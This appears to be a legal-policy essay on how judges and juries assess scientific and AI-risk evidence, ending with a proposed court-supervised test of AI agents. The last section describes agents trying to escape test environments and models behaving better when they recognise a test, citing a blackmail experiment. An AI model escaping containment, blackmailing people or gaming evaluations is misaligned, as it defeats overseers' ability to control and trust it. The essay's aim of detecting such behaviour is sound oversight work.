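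Irrelevant numbers can influence judges. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave hypothetical cases to 167 federal magistrate judges. In one case, the plaintiff had suffered terrible injuries, and some of the judges first had to rule on an absurd claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal suit. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, while the other judges averaged about $1.25 million. An unsupported estimate of AI catastrophe could have a similar effect on a judge who meant to ignore it.

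*Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019), a law review article, argues that judges overrate their own reasoning and so don't see when they need independent technical advice.

### Jurors, rival experts and hindsight

Jurors have similar trouble with flawed studies. In a 2009 experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriella Núñez, 248 people eligible for jury service read about a harassment trial. They rated the expert's research lower if it lacked a control group, but they didn't notice a confound or the risk that the researcher's expectations had influenced the results.

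Opposing experts are supposed to expose flaws in each other's work. When Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested this in 2008, an opposing expert made mock jurors more skeptical of all the expert testimony, whether the first expert's work was good or bad. In a civil suit against an AI company, that skepticism would usually help the company, because the plaintiff has to prove the case.

Jurors may also give more weight to a less accurate kind of forecast. Daniel Krauss and Bruce Sales (2001) asked mock jurors whether a convicted murderer would be dangerous in the future. A psychologist's personal judgment influenced them more than a statistical prediction, although statistical predictions are generally more accurate. The preference persisted despite cross-examination and opposing experts. A jury might likewise give more weight to a famous scientist's hunch about AI than to a careful evaluation.

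People who know that something went wrong tend to think it was easy to foresee. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who didn't know the outcome, 24 percent thought the city should take the precaution. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 percent thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Warning them about hindsight made almost no difference. Judges can sometimes resist this bias. In a 2011 study, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich found that judges ruled on police searches in much the same way whether or not they knew what the police had found.

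**Hindsight helps a family that sues a chatbot company after a death, but it can't help people who sue to prevent a catastrophe.** Jurors in the family's case know that the danger was real, while a judge considering a catastrophe that hasn't happened knows only that people have wrongly predicted disasters before.

Few experiments deal with AI evidence. In one, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI system had spotted the bleed, 73 percent sided with the patient, compared with 56 percent when no AI was involved. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist. This result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that jurors can use an error rate if someone explains it plainly.

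Most mock jurors read a summary and decide alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. In a study of about 3,500 criminal trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel (1966) found that the judge agreed with the jury's verdict 78 percent of the time, and disagreement was no more common when the evidence was difficult. A judge sitting alone would not obviously do better than a jury on claims about AI.

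### Where a judge can get help

| Aid | What it involves | Can the parties question the person? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | A neutral expert investigates and testifies | Yes | Neutral experts are hard to find |
| Technical adviser | An expert explains the science to the judge | Usually not | The parties may not know what the adviser said |
| Special master | An outsider hears evidence on certain issues and recommends findings | They can object to the judge | The judge may hand over too much |
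| Joint questioning | Both sides' experts testify together | Yes | A confident speaker can dominate |

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert who works for neither side. California judges have a similar power, so the judge hearing the four nonprofits' suit could use it. But judges rarely do this. In a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed such an expert, and about half of those had done so only once. Many judges thought appointing an expert interfered with the parties' right to present their own cases.

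The most famous success with court-appointed experts involved silicone breast implants, which thousands of women blamed for immune diseases. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating the federal suits, appointed four scientists from different fields. About two years later, they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. The plaintiffs objected that one of the four had taken money from an implant maker for other work. A judge would have even more trouble finding leading AI experts without ties to AI companies or to groups that campaign against them.

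A technical adviser acts more like a tutor. The judge in the record companies' suit against Napster, a music-sharing service, used one to help assess whether Napster's filter was blocking copyrighted songs, and the Ninth Circuit approved the arrangement in 2002. Using an adviser is quick and cheap, but the parties usually can't cross-examine the adviser, so a mistake may go unnoticed.

Special masters can handle technical disputes that would take too much of a judge's time. In 1997, the judge in an antitrust case against Microsoft assigned a large part of the case to Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who later filed the former OpenAI employees' brief. The D.C. Circuit reversed the assignment because judges have to decide the central questions themselves.

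Australian courts often question opposing experts together, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side, answer the judge's questions and challenge each other directly. When an Australian tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, most of its members liked it, but that doesn't prove their decisions became more accurate. The method is easiest to use without a jury, as in a suit for an injunction.

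Three of the judges Petroff interviewed did something similar on a smaller scale. They held a half-day tutorial on the basic science, and one asked the experts to spend a morning explaining what they agreed on.

Caudill argues in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus* that judges should find out what scientists agree on, which is easier than evaluating their expertise. This would work well for climate change, but it couldn't supply a probability of AI catastrophe, because researchers don't agree on one.

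### The judges' science manual

Judges can also read the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), produced with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Four of Petroff's seven judges relied on it, but many of the seven were advising on the new edition, so they are not typical. Two of the seven said that many other judges, and most of their law clerks, don't know the manual exists.

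The fourth edition, released on December 31, 2025, has a new chapter on AI by two law professors. The chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), mostly deals with whether to trust an AI system's output as evidence, such as a facial recognition match. Baker and Hobart knew of no court that had applied the Daubert factors to AI.

Several of their questions would also be useful in a case about dangerous AI, such as whether a system performs as well in the real world as in the laboratory. They describe an algorithm for diagnosing tuberculosis that had partly learned to recognize portable X-ray machines, which hospitals tend to use on sicker patients. It took outside reviewers to discover the shortcut. Baker and Hobart doubt that anyone can properly review an AI system without its algorithm, its weights and the data behind it. They are also skeptical of litigants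 who say trade secrets prevent them from showing this material even to a judge. A plaintiff seeking access to a model could quote them both.

One sentence in the chapter would be less helpful to that plaintiff: "Machines do what they are programmed to do." Baker and Hobart add that this includes learning on their own. But developers train large language models instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and many AI safety cases are about behavior that nobody intended. The chapter will also date quickly. Baker and Hobart predicted that the field would change before the manual was printed.

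Another new chapter, on climate science, was removed after about five weeks. In late January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center to remove it, calling it "advocacy-based" (Eos (2026)). They objected that its authors, who both had ties to a climate law center at Columbia University, had not consulted experts who disagreed with them. The Federal Judicial Center's director replied on February 6 in a one-sentence letter that the center had omitted the chapter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026).

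The National Academies kept the chapter on their website until August. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that they took it down weeks after President Donald Trump ordered officials to look into the Academies' funding. The Academies said they would review how they had produced the chapter, not whether climate science was valid.

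Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026) reports that the chapter's writers said scientists and judges had reviewed it as rigorously as every other chapter. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, called the removal "outrageous" and said politics should not affect the manual.

The critics later found better evidence for their complaint. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, describes emails that a House committee released. The National Academies first invited Michael Burger, a lawyer who represented governments suing oil companies, to write the chapter. Because of those lawsuits, the committee overseeing the manual decided in 2023 that he should not be an author. According to Pielke, a critic of the chapter, Burger kept helping to draft and edit it. *A Climate of Bias* (House Judiciary Committee Republicans,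 2026) announced a hearing for November 19 on environmental activists' influence on judges.

If Pielke's account is right, judges deserved to know about Burger's role. But his account doesn't show that the science was wrong, and the chapter also explained basics, such as the greenhouse effect, that judges in climate cases still need. A future chapter on AI catastrophe could face the same objection, because most people who know the subject well work for an AI company or have publicly taken a side.

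### A test that the court supervises

For a dispute about how a model behaves today, a judge could order a test. **An adviser or a manual helps a judge understand the parties' evidence, but a neutral expert who tests the model can produce new evidence.**

Suppose California asks a judge to make OpenAI keep its AI agents off the open internet during security tests. The state says that the agents still try to break out of the test environment, and OpenAI says it has fixed the problem. If each side hired its own tester, each would choose the scenarios that suited it. The judge could instead appoint one neutral expert and use the Australian method to design the test:

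1. The two sides' experts meet and agree on the model version, the tools it gets and what counts as an escape, before anyone sees a result.
2. Each side writes half of the scenarios and gives them only to the neutral expert, so that OpenAI can't train the model on them.
3. The neutral expert checks that the model is the one OpenAI actually uses, by comparing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each copy.
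4. The expert runs 3,000 trials on OpenAI's computers, in a sealed copy of the network, and keeps all the logs.
5. Both sides question the expert in court.

If the agents escaped in 12 of the 3,000 trials, the rate would be 0.4 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 0.7 percent. If OpenAI ran 100,000 similar tests a year, the judge could expect between 200 and 700 escapes. If there were no escapes at all, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to 100 a year. (The numbers are invented, and the ranges assume that the trials are independent.)

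The sealed network would prevent the test from causing the harm it was meant to detect. It would also protect OpenAI's secrets, since the expert would take nothing away. That might satisfy a judge worried about showing confidential material to a critic, as in Ben Zhao's case.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as Claude did in the blackmail experiment. The expert could build some scenarios from records of real work and compare the results with OpenAI's logs from ordinary use. If the model escaped less often in the obvious tests than in the realistic ones, the judge would have reason to distrust a good score.

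The test would also go out of date when OpenAI released its next model. A judge who ordered restrictions could avoid another trial by requiring OpenAI to repeat the test on each new model with fresh scenarios. These tests would not measure the chance of extinction. The judge would still have to decide how many escapes a year are too many, and the neutral expert has no special authority on that.
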